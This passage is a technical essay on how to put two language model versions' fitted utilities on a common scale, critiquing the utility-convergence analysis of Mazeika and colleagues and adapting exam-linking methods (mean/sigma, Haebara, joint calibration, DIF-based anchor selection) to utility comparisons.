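An outcome's apparent change also depends on which other outcomes are on the list. Dropping A from the example turns B's apparent rise of 0.12 into a fall of 0.07 and increases D's apparent rise from 0.67 to 0.97. Adding F instead turns A's apparent fall of 0.15 into a rise of 0.12. Neither edit to the list alters the utilities of the outcomes that remain. Two research groups could therefore test the same two versions and disagree about whether A had gained or lost value only because they used different lists.

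### Utility convergence

The best-known comparison of utilities across language models is the claim of Mazeika and colleagues that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. They call this utility convergence. Their main evidence is a grid of 21 models, ordered by score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, which shows how similar each pair's utilities are. They measure this with cosine similarity. For two lists of utilities u and w,

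cos(u, w) = Σuᵢwᵢ / ( √Σuᵢ² × √Σwᵢ² )

where i runs over the outcomes. The result is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, and −1 when it is a negative multiple. Doubling every number in a list multiplies the top and the bottom by 2, so cosine similarity doesn't depend on the unit.

The cosine similarity between two versions' utilities depends on where zero is set. In the example, the old and new utilities have a similarity of 0.77. Adding 3 to every utility in both versions leaves every choice probability the same but raises the similarity to 0.98, because both lists then contain only positive numbers and point in roughly the same direction. Shifting each version so that A has a utility of zero gives 0.95, and doing the same for E gives 0.75.

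Centring each list at its own mean removes this ambiguity, since the cosine then equals Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 0.83 here. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses Pearson's correlation to compare models' ratings of words with human ratings because the correlation is unaffected by differences in zero and unit.

Mazeika and colleagues don't mention centring when they describe the convergence experiment, but other parts of the paper suggest they may have done it. They call the results correlations, and in separate robustness checks they aligned the mean utilities, computed Pearson correlations and compared the resulting grids to the one for convergence. Their released code is a better guide than the wording for anyone relying on the exact figures.

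The zero probably doesn't explain the trend. A large offset shared by all the models would have pushed every similarity close to 1, even between small models, but similarity rose substantially with capability.

Noise is a more plausible source of distortion. Small models answer less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more random error, which makes two lists look less alike even if the underlying values are the same. Some of the apparent convergence could therefore come from measuring the larger models more precisely. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that large models learn similar values from overlapping training data, and both causes could contribute. One way to separate them would be to fit each model twice, on separate halves of its answers, and check how closely the two sets of utilities agree.

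As a second piece of evidence, they grouped each model with the four models closest to it on MMLU, calculated the standard deviation of each outcome's utility within the group, and averaged over the outcomes. This average fell steeply as capability rose, with a correlation of −97.6%.

Unlike cosine similarity, the average standard deviation between the two versions depends on the unit. In the running example, it is 0.3. Halving the unit for both versions doubles it to 0.6, although the versions are no less alike.

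It is unclear what sets the unit in these fits. If the noise were fixed at 1, more decisive models would have more spread-out utilities, which would tend to push the average up as capability rose and make the reported fall more striking. But Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each outcome, so something else must set their unit. They say their utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3, as standardised utilities would, though the range alone doesn't prove that they standardised them.

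If each version's utilities were standardised separately, the unit is no longer a problem, but the second piece of evidence adds little to the first. The average squared difference between two standardised lists with correlation r is exactly 2(1 − r). A higher correlation guarantees a smaller difference, so the two plots would largely show the same thing.

### Other comparisons between models

Mazeika and colleagues also compared models' political values. They fitted utilities to 150 proposals for US policy, both for the models and for more than 30 political figures and party averages simulated by a language model. They then placed all of these on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists of utilities differ most. The two directions accounted for 74.0% and 8.8% of the variation. Most language models were close together on the map,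 which the researchers took as a sign of similar political values.

Positions on such a map depend on the unit of utility unless the utilities are standardised first. If a model becomes less decisive and its utilities shrink, its point moves towards the position of someone indifferent between all the policies. The model could then look more moderate even though it still ranks the policies in the same order.

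This matters for one of the few comparisons of the same model before and after a deliberate change in its values. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizen assembly by giving a language model profiles based on US census data and asking six of these "citizens" to vote on each question. They then trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the vote shares. On questions held back from training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This comparison needs no common scale because it only counts choices.

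They also reported that the model's political bias was visibly smaller on the map, but this evidence is weaker. A model trained on vote shares learns to give split answers whenever the citizens disagree, which can make it less decisive. If the map used utilities that hadn't been standardised, some of the movement could reflect less decisive answers rather than different political preferences.

Other researchers have mostly avoided comparing utilities directly. When Nutter and colleagues compared checkpoints, they looked at decisiveness and at the probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Both measures use choice probabilities, so the checkpoints' utilities don't have to share a zero or a unit. They also evaluated every model on the same resampled pairs when estimating the uncertainty in decisiveness, so that differences between questions couldn't be mistaken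 for differences between models.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when offered an outcome they prefer. They chose the outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each model's own ranking, so they didn't need a utility of 1 to mean the same thing for two models.

The same problem arises when one model answers in different settings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed much the same. But exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

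Their result also means that, whatever the normalisation, both versions must be given the same prompts in the same setting before their scales can be meaningfully linked. If an analyst questions the old version without context and the new version in the middle of a writing task, the setting alone can produce a large difference in preferences.

None of these studies, and no other known published study, estimates a slope and an intercept to convert one version's utilities to another's scale. The main obstacle is probably having to defend an assumption about which values stayed the same, since the arithmetic takes only a few lines.

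### The debate about comparing people

Economists and philosophers have long faced the same problem with people. A person's choices, including choices between gambles, leave the zero and unit of their utility scale arbitrary. Ann's choices can show that she prefers tea to coffee, and how strongly compared with her other preferences, but not whether her preference is stronger than Bob's. Choosing the policy with the greatest total utility requires a way to put Ann and Bob on one scale.

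The 0–1 rule gives each person's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. It is appealing because nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel everything more intensely than others. But it requires every person to have a best and a worst outcome, so it can't be applied to someone whose preferences have no upper limit.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being is nothing more than the satisfaction of preferences, the 0–1 rule is the right way to compare people whose preferences have a top and a bottom. On that view, all that matters is how far up a person's own scale an outcome lies. But he thought the resulting comparisons had no ethical significance. Someone with modest hopes and someone with grand ones could both be halfway up their scales without being equally well off. Hausman concluded that well-being must be something other than the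 satisfaction of preferences.

One reply is to use evidence besides preferences. People judge how much others care about something from their faces, their behaviour and what they are willing to give up, assuming that human beings are broadly similar. Someone who accepts such evidence can compare Ann and Bob without the 0–1 rule. A sceptic can answer that the comparison then depends mainly on the assumption of similarity, which preferences alone could never confirm.

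In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord asked instead which normalisation would be fair to people, and to rival moral theories that someone is undecided between. They argued for giving each party's utilities the same variance, which amounts to standardising, because this most plausibly gives each party an "equal say". They proved that this method has desirable properties that other normalisations lack, but accepted that different starting assumptions could favour a different method.

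Giving everyone's utilities equal variance is less vulnerable to extreme outcomes than the 0–1 rule. Suppose Ann and Bob have identical preferences over 100 outcomes, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and Bob also longs for another outcome with a utility of 10. Under the 0–1 rule, this extra outcome shrinks his other preferences by a factor of 10. With equal variance, they shrink by a factor of about 3.4. Bob still loses some influence over ordinary decisions because of something he may never get.

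Equal variance also requires a list of outcomes, or some way of weighting them, and the comparison changes with the list. Defenders can reply that a fair procedure always needs an agreed list of options. That is reasonable for a vote, where the parties can settle the list in advance, but less satisfactory for measurement, because adding F to the example should not change what an analyst concludes about A.

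The purpose of the comparison matters even more than the list. Someone who wants to give two voters equal influence has a reason to assign them equal variance, even if one cares far more about the result. But an analyst who compares two versions of a language model wants to find out whether the spread of their values has changed. Assigning them equal variance assumes that it hasn't before the analyst has looked at the evidence, and fairness to the two versions is no reason to think the assumption true.

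The analyst has one advantage over someone comparing Ann with Bob. Two versions of a model often share much of their training data, so it may be reasonable to assume that many of their values have stayed the same. But that doesn't justify assuming that the versions value every outcome on the list equally, including outcomes whose values the developer tried to change.

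## How anchor outcomes carry one scale onto the other

An analyst can choose a few outcomes in advance as anchors and compute the slope and intercept from those alone, whereas standardising uses every outcome as an anchor. Exam boards have linked tests this way for decades, and most of their methods can be adapted to utilities.

From here on the link runs from the new scale to the old one, so that all results are in the old version's units:

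new utility in old units = slope × new utility + intercept.

In the example, the correct slope is now 0.5 instead of 2, the intercept is still 0, and E's fall is 1 instead of 2.

### The same problem in testing

Suppose two groups of students sit different exams that share some questions. Item response theory (IRT), the family of models that places questions and students on one scale, gives each question a curve. The curve shows how the chance of a correct answer rises with a student's ability θ. One common form is

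P(correct) = Φ( a(θ − b) )

where b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a student has an even chance of getting it right, and a is its discrimination, which measures how steeply the curve rises. Many exam boards use a slightly different curve and add a parameter for guessing, but the linking problem is the same.

The students' answers don't determine the zero or the unit of ability. Hanson and Beguin (1999) explain in *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters* that the software they studied gives each group's abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the second group is more able than the first, a shared question therefore looks easier in the second fit. Apart from estimation error, the two sets of numbers differ only by a linear map. Replacing every ability θ with kθ + c, each difficulty b with kb + c, and each discrimination a with a/k leaves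 the probabilities the same.

The means and standard deviations of a Thurstonian model behave the same way. Difficulty b corresponds to an outcome's mean utility μ, and discrimination a corresponds to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome's noise. A student of ability θ corresponds to an outcome being compared with the first, with utility fixed at θ and no noise.

The analogy with exams is limited because an exam has thousands of takers, who usually answer each question once, while a model version is a single respondent that answers the same question many times. An exam's scale can take its unit from the spread of students' abilities, but a single version has no such spread, so its unit has to come from something else, such as the noise in its answers.

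A more serious difference is that a utility depends on the version as much as on the outcome, whereas difficulty in IRT is a property of the question. If the IRT model fits, a question has the same difficulty for weak and strong students once both groups are on one scale, so exam boards have a reason to trust shared questions as anchors. But a developer may have trained the new version specifically to change an outcome's utility, so an analyst needs a separate argument that each anchor outcome's utility has stayed the same.

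### Shared questions and shared test takers

Two exams can be linked through questions that appear on both or through people who sit both. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the second approach in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, with language models as the test takers. Estimating the difficulty of thousands of benchmark questions all at once took too much computation, so they split the 5,600 questions of one benchmark, HellaSwag, into 50 subsets and fitted each one separately. The same 3,467 models had answered every question, so the researchers could align the subsets by matching the average and spread of the models' abilities. Few human exams can have the same people answer every question, because people get tired and improve with practice.

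Someone comparing the values of two versions can't use shared test takers, because the versions are the test takers and their values may differ. Asking a third model the same questions wouldn't help, since its utilities have their own zero and unit and its choices provide no information about the other two.

Two scales are easier to link when they come from the same version, as when an analyst splits a long list of outcomes in half and fits each half separately. If the version is equally noisy on both halves and both fits set the noise to 1, the two scales have the same unit, so one outcome that appears in both halves is enough to align their zeros. Linking two versions takes at least two shared outcomes, because their units may also differ.

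### Matching the mean and spread of the anchors

The simplest method is mean/sigma, which Weeks (2010), in *plink*, traces to work by Marco in 1977. If every anchor has kept its value, its old utility equals k times its new utility plus c, for the same k and c throughout. Adding c moves all the anchors equally and leaves their standard deviation (SD) alone, while multiplying by k multiplies the standard deviation by k. Therefore

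k = SD(old anchors) / SD(new anchors)

c = mean(old anchors) − k × mean(new anchors)

In *IRT Equating Methods*, Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 shared questions. The questions' difficulties have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first fit, and a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.97 in the second. To convert the second scale to the first, the slope is 1.06/0.97, or 1.09, and the intercept is 0.76 − 1.09 × 0.43, or 0.29. The analyst then multiplies the difficulty of every question in the second fit, shared or not, by the slope and adds the intercept.

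In the running example, suppose the analyst chooses A and C as anchors. Their old utilities, −1 and 0, have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their new utilities, −2 and 0, have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The slope is 0.5 and the intercept is −0.5 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0. These values give the correct link.

Suppose the analyst chooses A and E instead, not knowing that E has lost value. The old utilities are −1 and 1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new ones are −2 and 0, with a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation. The slope and intercept are therefore both 1.

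| Outcome | Old | New | New in old units, anchors A and C | Change | New in old units, anchors A and E | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1.5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

With A and C as anchors, only E loses value. With A and E as anchors, that loss disappears, and B, C and D seem to gain value even though they haven't changed. D's apparent gain of 1.5 is larger than E's real loss.

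Nothing in the second calculation looks wrong, since both anchors land exactly on their old values, as they did in the first. Exam boards run the same risk when a shared question becomes easier, for example because its answer has leaked. According to *Finding Stability* (2022), they commonly leave out questions whose parameters differ significantly between two sittings, since these can distort the slope and intercept.

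An analyst could instead plot the old utilities of the anchors against the new ones and fit a regression line. This agrees with mean/sigma when the anchors all lie exactly on one line. Otherwise the regression line is flatter, because regression predicts one variable from the other and its predictions are pulled towards the average. The slope then depends on which variable is being predicted. With all five outcomes as anchors, regressing old on new gives a slope of 0.58, so the reverse conversion should have the reciprocal slope, 1.73, but regressing new on old gives 1.2. The mean/sigma slopes are 0.69 and 1.44, which are reciprocals. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists this symmetry among the requirements of equating and rules out prediction lines because they lack it.

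### Matching the noise

Mean/mean, which Loyd and Hoover introduced in 1980, takes the slope from the average discrimination of the shared questions instead of the spread of their difficulties. Since discrimination corresponds to 1/σ, the version for outcomes is

k = mean(1/σ_new) / mean(1/σ_old)

and the intercept comes from the means as before. The formula works when only the unit has changed. If the new scale's unit is twice as large, every σ on it is half as large, every 1/σ doubles, and k is 2.

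The method assumes that discrimination is a stable property of an exam question. When the method is applied to outcomes, the corresponding assumption is that the new version is exactly as noisy about the anchors as the old one. This is often false, because decisiveness varies so much between versions.

In the running example, both fits set the noise to the same number, so the mean/mean method gives a slope of 1 whichever anchors the analyst chooses. Even when the anchors are A, B, C and D, which all kept their value, the intercept is 0.25 and every outcome appears to change. A appears to fall by 0.75 and D to rise by 0.75. E also appears to fall by 0.75, though it actually fell by 1.

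Estimating a separate variance for each outcome, as Mazeika and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. If a version becomes twice as decisive about everything, the noise on every outcome halves, and an analyst using mean/mean would mistake that for a change of unit. Mean/mean is suitable when the analyst has independent grounds for thinking the noise has stayed the same. Otherwise mean/sigma is safer, since it uses only the means.

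### Matching whole curves

Haebara (1980) and Stocking and Lord developed methods that use difficulty and discrimination together. Both methods find the slope and intercept that bring the curves of the shared questions as close together as possible. Haebara's method squares the gaps between the two curves of each question and adds them up. The Stocking-Lord method first adds the curves of all the shared questions, which gives the expected score on them at each ability, and then squares the gap between the two totals.

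To adapt these methods to outcomes, imagine comparing each anchor with a reference outcome that has utility θ and no noise. The anchor wins with probability

Φ( (μ − θ) / σ )

As θ rises, this curve falls from 1 to 0. It passes one half where θ equals μ, and it is steeper when σ is small. A link with slope k and intercept c moves the new version's curve for anchor s to

Φ( (kμ_new,s + c − θ) / (kσ_new,s) )

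Haebara's method then chooses k and c to minimise

Σ_θ Σ_s [ Φ( (μ_old,s − θ) / σ_old,s ) − Φ( (kμ_new,s + c − θ) / (kσ_new,s) ) ]²

where the first sum runs over a grid of values of θ. The Stocking-Lord version puts the sum over anchors inside the square. This adaptation is a new derivation from the testing formulas, and no known study has tried it on a language model.

The direct translation gives the wrong slope when decisiveness changes. In the example, we use A to D as anchors, divide the noise equally between the two outcomes in each pair (so that each σ is 0.71), and weight all values of θ equally over a wide range. At the correct slope of 0.5, each anchor's two curves pass one half at the same point, but the new curve is twice as steep. A larger slope reduces this mismatch in steepness but introduces some mismatch in position. Haebara's method gives a slope of about 0.59, and Stocking-Lord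 gives about 0.65. With a slope of 0.65, A appears to have fallen by 0.23 and D to have risen by 0.23, although all four anchors kept their value.

The remedy is to use the old version's σ in both curves:

Φ( (μ_old,s − θ) / σ_old,s ) and Φ( (kμ_new,s + c − θ) / σ_old,s )

The curves now differ only in position, so the correct link makes them coincide. Both methods give a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. Exam boards need this change less because they expect a question to discriminate equally well in both groups.

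With this change, Haebara's method is probably the better choice for utilities. In the Stocking-Lord total, a rise in one anchor can partly cancel a fall in another. That does little harm when only the total score matters, but someone studying values needs to know whether each anchor has moved.

Haebara's method also limits the influence of a bad anchor. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so an anchor that has moved a long way adds to the sum roughly in proportion to the distance it moved. In mean/sigma, its contribution to the variance grows with the square of that distance. One bad anchor among many will therefore distort the Haebara link less than the mean/sigma link, though it can distort both.

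The usual calculation carries one scale onto the other and treats the second as error-free. Haebara's symmetric version, which Weeks describes, also carries the second scale back onto the first and minimises the two sums together. This is sensible for two versions of a language model, because both sets of utilities contain sampling error.

### How the methods perform on exam data

Stocking and Lord (1982), in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, tried mean/sigma and their own curve-matching method on data from 12 sittings of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college admissions exam. Both methods worked well for the verbal questions and most of the mathematical ones. Where mean/sigma was unsatisfactory, curve matching worked better, particularly for the discriminations. This is good evidence for matching curves when discrimination is stable, but it doesn't necessarily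 apply to model versions with different amounts of noise.

A simulation by the measurement researcher Derek Briggs shows why mean/sigma can fail. In *IRT Equating using mirt*, a teaching chapter written with the coding tool Claude Code, Briggs generated answers from two groups of 500 students to two 20-question tests with ten questions in common. The second group's abilities had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the first group's scale, so the correct intercept is 0.5 and the correct slope is 0.8.

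| Method | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Mean/mean | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mean/sigma | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Stocking-Lord | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Correct values | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Mean/sigma did worst because of a few easy questions. One had a difficulty of −0.92 in the first fit and −3.34 in the second, and another went from −0.80 to −2.49. These extreme values increased the spread of the second set of difficulties, which lowered the slope. Leaving out these two questions raises the mean/sigma slope from 0.51 to 0.68, almost the same as Stocking-Lord's.

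This is one small simulated data set, and Briggs warns that such estimates are noisy, so the methods could rank differently on another. But the cause of the failure is likely to recur with utilities, because a question that nearly everyone gets right is like an outcome that nearly always wins. Such an outcome makes a bad anchor even if its value hasn't changed.

### Fitting both versions together

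The methods so far start from two separate fits. In joint calibration (testing researchers call it concurrent), the analyst puts all the answers into one fit that contains the link. Let w_old(x) be the old version's value for outcome x, and write the new version's value as

w_new(x) = w_old(x) + δ(x)

where δ(x) is the value shift. The old version chooses x over y with probability Φ( w_old(x) − w_old(y) ), and the new version with probability

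Φ( λ( w_new(x) − w_new(y) ) )

where λ is the new version's decisiveness relative to the old. All the values and shifts are in the old version's units. In the example λ is 2, δ is −1 for E, and δ is 0 for the other outcomes.

Setting one outcome's old value to zero fixes the zero of w_old but leaves the new version's zero and unit free, so any positive λ will fit the choices with some set of shifts. The analyst therefore adds two more constraints, one for the unit and one for the zero, by setting δ to 0 for two anchors.

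The two anchors must differ in utility. C and E are both at 0 on the new scale, so finding the slope from them alone would require dividing by zero.

With only two anchors, the analyst can check whether they kept their order but not whether they kept their values, because any two that keep their order produce a link that fits them perfectly, as A and E did. Each extra anchor adds one check, so m anchors give m − 2 checks. Suppose the analyst uses A, C and E. A and C imply that λ is 2, while A and E imply that it is 1, so at least one of the three must have changed in value. The disagreement doesn't identify which one, since C could have changed instead of E. In real data, sampling error alone will make anchors disagree slightly, so the analyst also needs standard errors for the link.

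The Swait-Louviere test is the special case in which every outcome is an anchor. With K outcomes, this leaves K − 2 checks, which is why the test for common utilities had K − 2 degrees of freedom. Joint calibration relaxes this requirement by letting the outcomes that aren't anchors shift.

A third option is fixed-parameter calibration. The analyst fits the old version first, then holds the anchors at their old values while fitting the new version. This puts the other outcomes directly on the old scale. In Briggs's simulation, this method gave the second group a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with true values of 0.5 and 0.8.

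When Briggs fixed the anchors, he had to let the software estimate the second group's mean and spread. For utilities, the analyst has to let it estimate λ. If the analyst fixes A at −1 and C at 0 but leaves the noise at 1, the fit can't represent that the new version is more decisive. The new version's choices between D and C then imply a value of 1 for D, while its choices between D and A imply a value of 2. The fit will place D between 1 and 2, although D's value is still 0.5.

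### Separate or joint fits

Hanson and Beguin compared separate and joint calibration by simulating students' answers, using question parameters from two 60-question mathematics tests by ACT, an American testing company. The tests shared 20 or 10 questions, and each had 3,000 or 1,000 takers. The group taking the second test was either equal in ability to the group taking the first or one standard deviation better. For separate calibration, they tried all four linking methods. They generated 50 data sets for each condition, ran the calibrations in two computer programs, and measured how closely the estimates matched the true curves and the true conversion between scores.

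Joint calibration produced less error more often than not. Hanson and Beguin still didn't recommend abandoning separate fits, because other research had reached different conclusions. In a 1998 simulation, Kim and Cohen had found the two approaches about equally accurate, except that separate fits did better when the tests shared few questions. But that study used different programs for the separate and joint fits, so the software may have caused some of the difference. Most joint runs in one of Hanson and Beguin's two programs also failed to converge fully when the groups differed in ability, although they came close.

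These simulations assumed that a single ability explained all the answers. Beguin and Hanson (2001), in *Effect of Noncompensatory Multidimensionality on Separate and Concurrent estimation*, later simulated answers that depended on two abilities, where strength in one couldn't make up for weakness in the other, and fitted a model with only one ability. Psychometricians have generally concluded from this research that joint calibration is more accurate when the model fits but less robust when it doesn't.

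*Comparison of Three IRT Linking Procedures in the Random Groups Equating Design* (Lee and Ban, 2007) tests what happens when the assumption behind the link is false. One group takes an old test. Later, a second group takes the same old test and a third takes a new one. The link assumes that the second and third groups are equally able, so the second group's results can connect the new test to the first group's scale. Lee and Ban simulated groups of 3,000 and 500 students. In some simulations, the second and third groups differed in ability by 0.2 or 0.5 standard deviations, but the software still treated them as equal.

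Joint, separate and fixed-parameter calibration gave similar results when the groups really were equal, and error grew as the groups differed more. Separate and fixed-parameter calibration did better when the third group was the more able one, and joint calibration did better when the second group was. In one condition with 500 students, the second group was one standard deviation better than the first, and the third was half a standard deviation better than the first. Leaving out the link didn't cause the large bias there that it caused elsewhere. The link moved the third group by 1 standard deviation instead of 0.5, which was as large an error as not moving it at all.

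A design that requires randomly assigned groups can't link versions of a language model, because the versions aren't randomly assigned. A false assumption about the groups has much the same effect as a bad anchor, and a more sophisticated method doesn't fix it.

Separate fits are the better place to start for utilities. The main advantage of joint calibration is less random error, because it estimates each anchor from both sets of answers. This matters when a test has 1,000 takers, but it matters less for language models, whose answers are easy to collect. A joint fit also has to give a bad anchor such as E one value for both versions. If the other anchors are inconsistent with that value, the compromise distorts both versions' utilities. After separate fits, a bad anchor distorts only the link, and trying a different set of anchors takes seconds. A joint fit is more useful at the end, to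 check a proposed set of anchors against all the answers at once.

### How many anchors, and which ones

Moses cites a long-standing recommendation that two exams share at least 20 questions or 20% of the test. For the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues, 20% would be 100 anchors. The rule comes from experience with exams, and no one has tested it on utilities, but having many anchors provides many checks and limits the damage a single bad anchor can do.

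Exam boards also want the shared questions to represent the whole test in content and difficulty. Only part of this advice applies to a study of values. Anchors should cover a wide range of utilities, because two outcomes close together give an unreliable slope, and a small error in the slope produces a large error at the far end of the scale. They should also come from several subject areas, so that a shift in one area can't move all of them together. But a fully representative set would include outcomes whose utilities the developer tried to change. If the new version's training was meant to affect its attitude to shutdown, outcomes about shutdown should not be anchors, even if they represent the list well.

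Both versions should answer the same comparisons involving the anchors, in the same format. Moses notes that exam boards put shared questions in similar positions on both tests, because a question's context can affect the answers. Mazeika and colleagues' adaptive procedure would give the two versions different pairs. If the utility model fitted perfectly, this would affect only the precision of the estimates, but unusable replies and caps on probabilities can make an anchor's position depend on which outcomes it was compared with. Using a fixed set of anchor pairs for both versions reduces this problem, and the analyst can still choose the remaining pairs adaptively.

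These rules narrow the choice of anchors but don't prove that any outcome has kept its value. Training a version to deny having personal desires could lower the utility of every gift on the list of Mazeika and colleagues at once. Even the kayak could be affected, though no developer is likely to have trained a model to value kayaks differently. If all the anchors were gifts, they would still agree perfectly with one another and pass all m − 2 checks, and everything else would appear to have gained value. An analyst without a convincing argument for particular anchors has to look for stable outcomes in the data.

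## How to find which outcomes moved when no anchor is known to be stable

An analyst needs stable anchors to find out which outcomes have moved, but can't tell which anchors are stable without already knowing what moved. If the analyst has no outside reason to think any outcome is stable, the same set of model choices has to be used both to pick the anchors and to find the outcomes that moved.

Researchers who study testing have worked on this problem for decades under the name differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The counterpart for utilities is an outcome whose utility still differs between two model versions after their scales are linked.

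Survey researchers have the same problem. In *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, Zheng (2026) compares Black and White Americans on a scale made of four questions about raising children. Unless at least one question works the same way in both groups, researchers can't distinguish a real difference in attitudes from a difference in how people read the questions. Zheng picks anchors by testing which questions are stable across the groups, but such a test already needs a common scale. The paper's simulation makes four of eight questions stable by construction and uses those four as anchors, so it doesn't show whether the tests find the right anchors.

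### Choices reveal only relative changes

Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, argue that it is a mistake to search for individual questions that changed. They mainly study the Rasch model, a form of IRT in which all questions have the same discrimination, so only the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The answers then determine how much harder one question is than another, but not how hard either question is. If the difference in difficulty between two questions varies between groups, the pair has changed, but the data can't show which question is responsible.

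In *A Different View on DIF*, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) imagine three arithmetic questions that primary and secondary pupils both answer. The difference in difficulty between the second and third questions is the same for both groups, but the first question's difficulty relative to them is not. An analyst could use the second and third as anchors because they are the larger stable set. Experts on the curriculum might prefer the first, a plain subtraction that both groups should find easy. Both analyses fit the answers equally well, but half of one group passes the test when the second and third questions are the anchors, and only about 10% when the first is.

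The problem is harder for utilities because their unit is arbitrary as well as their zero, so a gap may double only because the new version chooses more decisively. Bechger and Maris show that when the unit is arbitrary, the data determine only the ratios of gaps, so a meaningful comparison needs at least three items. In the example, C, D and E are evenly spaced in the old version, but E is level with C in the new one. Changing the zero or unit could not produce this, so at least one of the three has moved relative to the other two.

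The choices can't show which outcomes moved, because two different accounts reproduce all ten choice probabilities. In the first, E fell by 1 and the new version is twice as decisive. In the second, which comes from using A and E as anchors, B, C and D rose and decisiveness stayed the same. For example, D is 0.5 above C in the first account, so the new version chooses D over C with probability Φ(2 × 0.5). In the second, D is 1 above C, so the probability is Φ(1 × 1). Both equal 0.84.

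In a third account, B and E stay fixed. The table compares the three accounts, with all changes in the old version's units. Its last three columns show how each account scores on criteria explained below.

| Outcomes held still | New version's decisiveness relative to old | Changes | Sum of changes, ignoring sign | Sum of square roots | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | E −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
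| A, E | 1 | B +0.5, C +1, D +1.5 | 3 | 2.93 | 0.53 |
| B, E | 0.67 | A −1, C +1, D +2 | 4 | 3.41 | 0.50 |

Most people would pick the first account because it needs only one outcome to change. That choice assumes that few outcomes changed, and every remedy below relies on some form of this assumption.

### Removing suspects one at a time

Iterative purification starts by treating every outcome as an anchor. The analyst links the scales, drops the outcomes that seem to have moved, links the scales again using the rest, and repeats until the set of anchors stops changing. The method assumes that the first link, though distorted, is accurate enough to flag the right outcomes.

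In the example, matching the mean and spread of all five outcomes makes E appear to fall by 0.72, D to rise by 0.47 and C to rise by 0.28, while A and B hardly move. E has the largest apparent change, so the analyst drops it. Matching the remaining four outcomes gives the correct link, and the apparent changes in C and D disappear.

Removing flagged questions can also change which of the remaining ones are flagged. Bechger and Maris analysed six questions answered by 2,768 trainee teachers in the Netherlands, comparing those with a vocational education to those who came straight from secondary school. Three standard tests all flagged questions 14, 16, 22 and 24. After 14 and 16 were removed, the same tests stopped flagging 22 and 24 and started flagging question 3. The pairwise gaps explain why. The questions seem to form three clusters, each of which keeps its internal spacing: question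 3 alone, 14 with 16, and 20 with 22 and 24. Removing one cluster changes which of the others looks unusual.

Bechger and Maris also object that purification doesn't give a valid statistical test when more than one question has changed. Each test checks whether one question has changed, assuming that the others haven't, so if several have changed, the null hypothesis and its alternative can both be false.

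### Criteria that prefer a few large changes

An analyst can score whole links instead of judging outcomes one by one, and choose the link that concentrates the change in as few outcomes as possible. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) does this with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The method slides one group's question difficulties past the other's, computes the gap for every question at each position, and chooses the position where the gaps are most unequal. With m questions, the index is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 − 1/m when only one question has a gap.

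Their method assumes a common unit, so only the zero has to be found. Extending it to the three accounts in the table gives a score of 0.80 for the fall in E, the highest possible with five outcomes, and about 0.5 for the other two accounts.

The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén published in 2014, is similar and also works when the unit is free. As Strobl and colleagues describe it, the method finds the link that minimises the sum of the square roots of the gaps. This favours a link that leaves one outcome far out of place over one that leaves many slightly out of place. For example, one gap of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while four gaps of 0.25 add 2. Squaring the gaps, as least-squares methods do, would reverse the order, giving 1 for the single gap and 0.25 for the four small ones.

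Penalised estimation builds the same preference into the joint fit of both versions. Every outcome gets its own shift δ, and the analyst maximises

log-likelihood − ρ × Σ|δ(x)|

where ρ sets how heavily the fit penalises shifts. The three accounts have the same likelihood, so the penalty alone decides between them, and it chooses the fall in E because 1 is less than 3 or 4. Normally a penalty matters less as data accumulate, but no number of answers could outweigh its choice between accounts that fit equally well.

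An analyst can define the correct link as the one with the smallest sum of absolute shifts, then compute a standard error for each outcome's shift. This gives confidence intervals without known anchors. The intervals account only for sampling error, so they can all be narrow and wrong if the link chosen this way is wrong.

### A link made from medians

One method from robust statistics is simple enough to do by hand. For each pair of outcomes, we divide the utility gap between them in the new version by the gap in the old one. This ratio is the slope that the pair alone would give for converting the old scale to the new.

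| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | | | 2 | 0 |
| D | | | | −2 |

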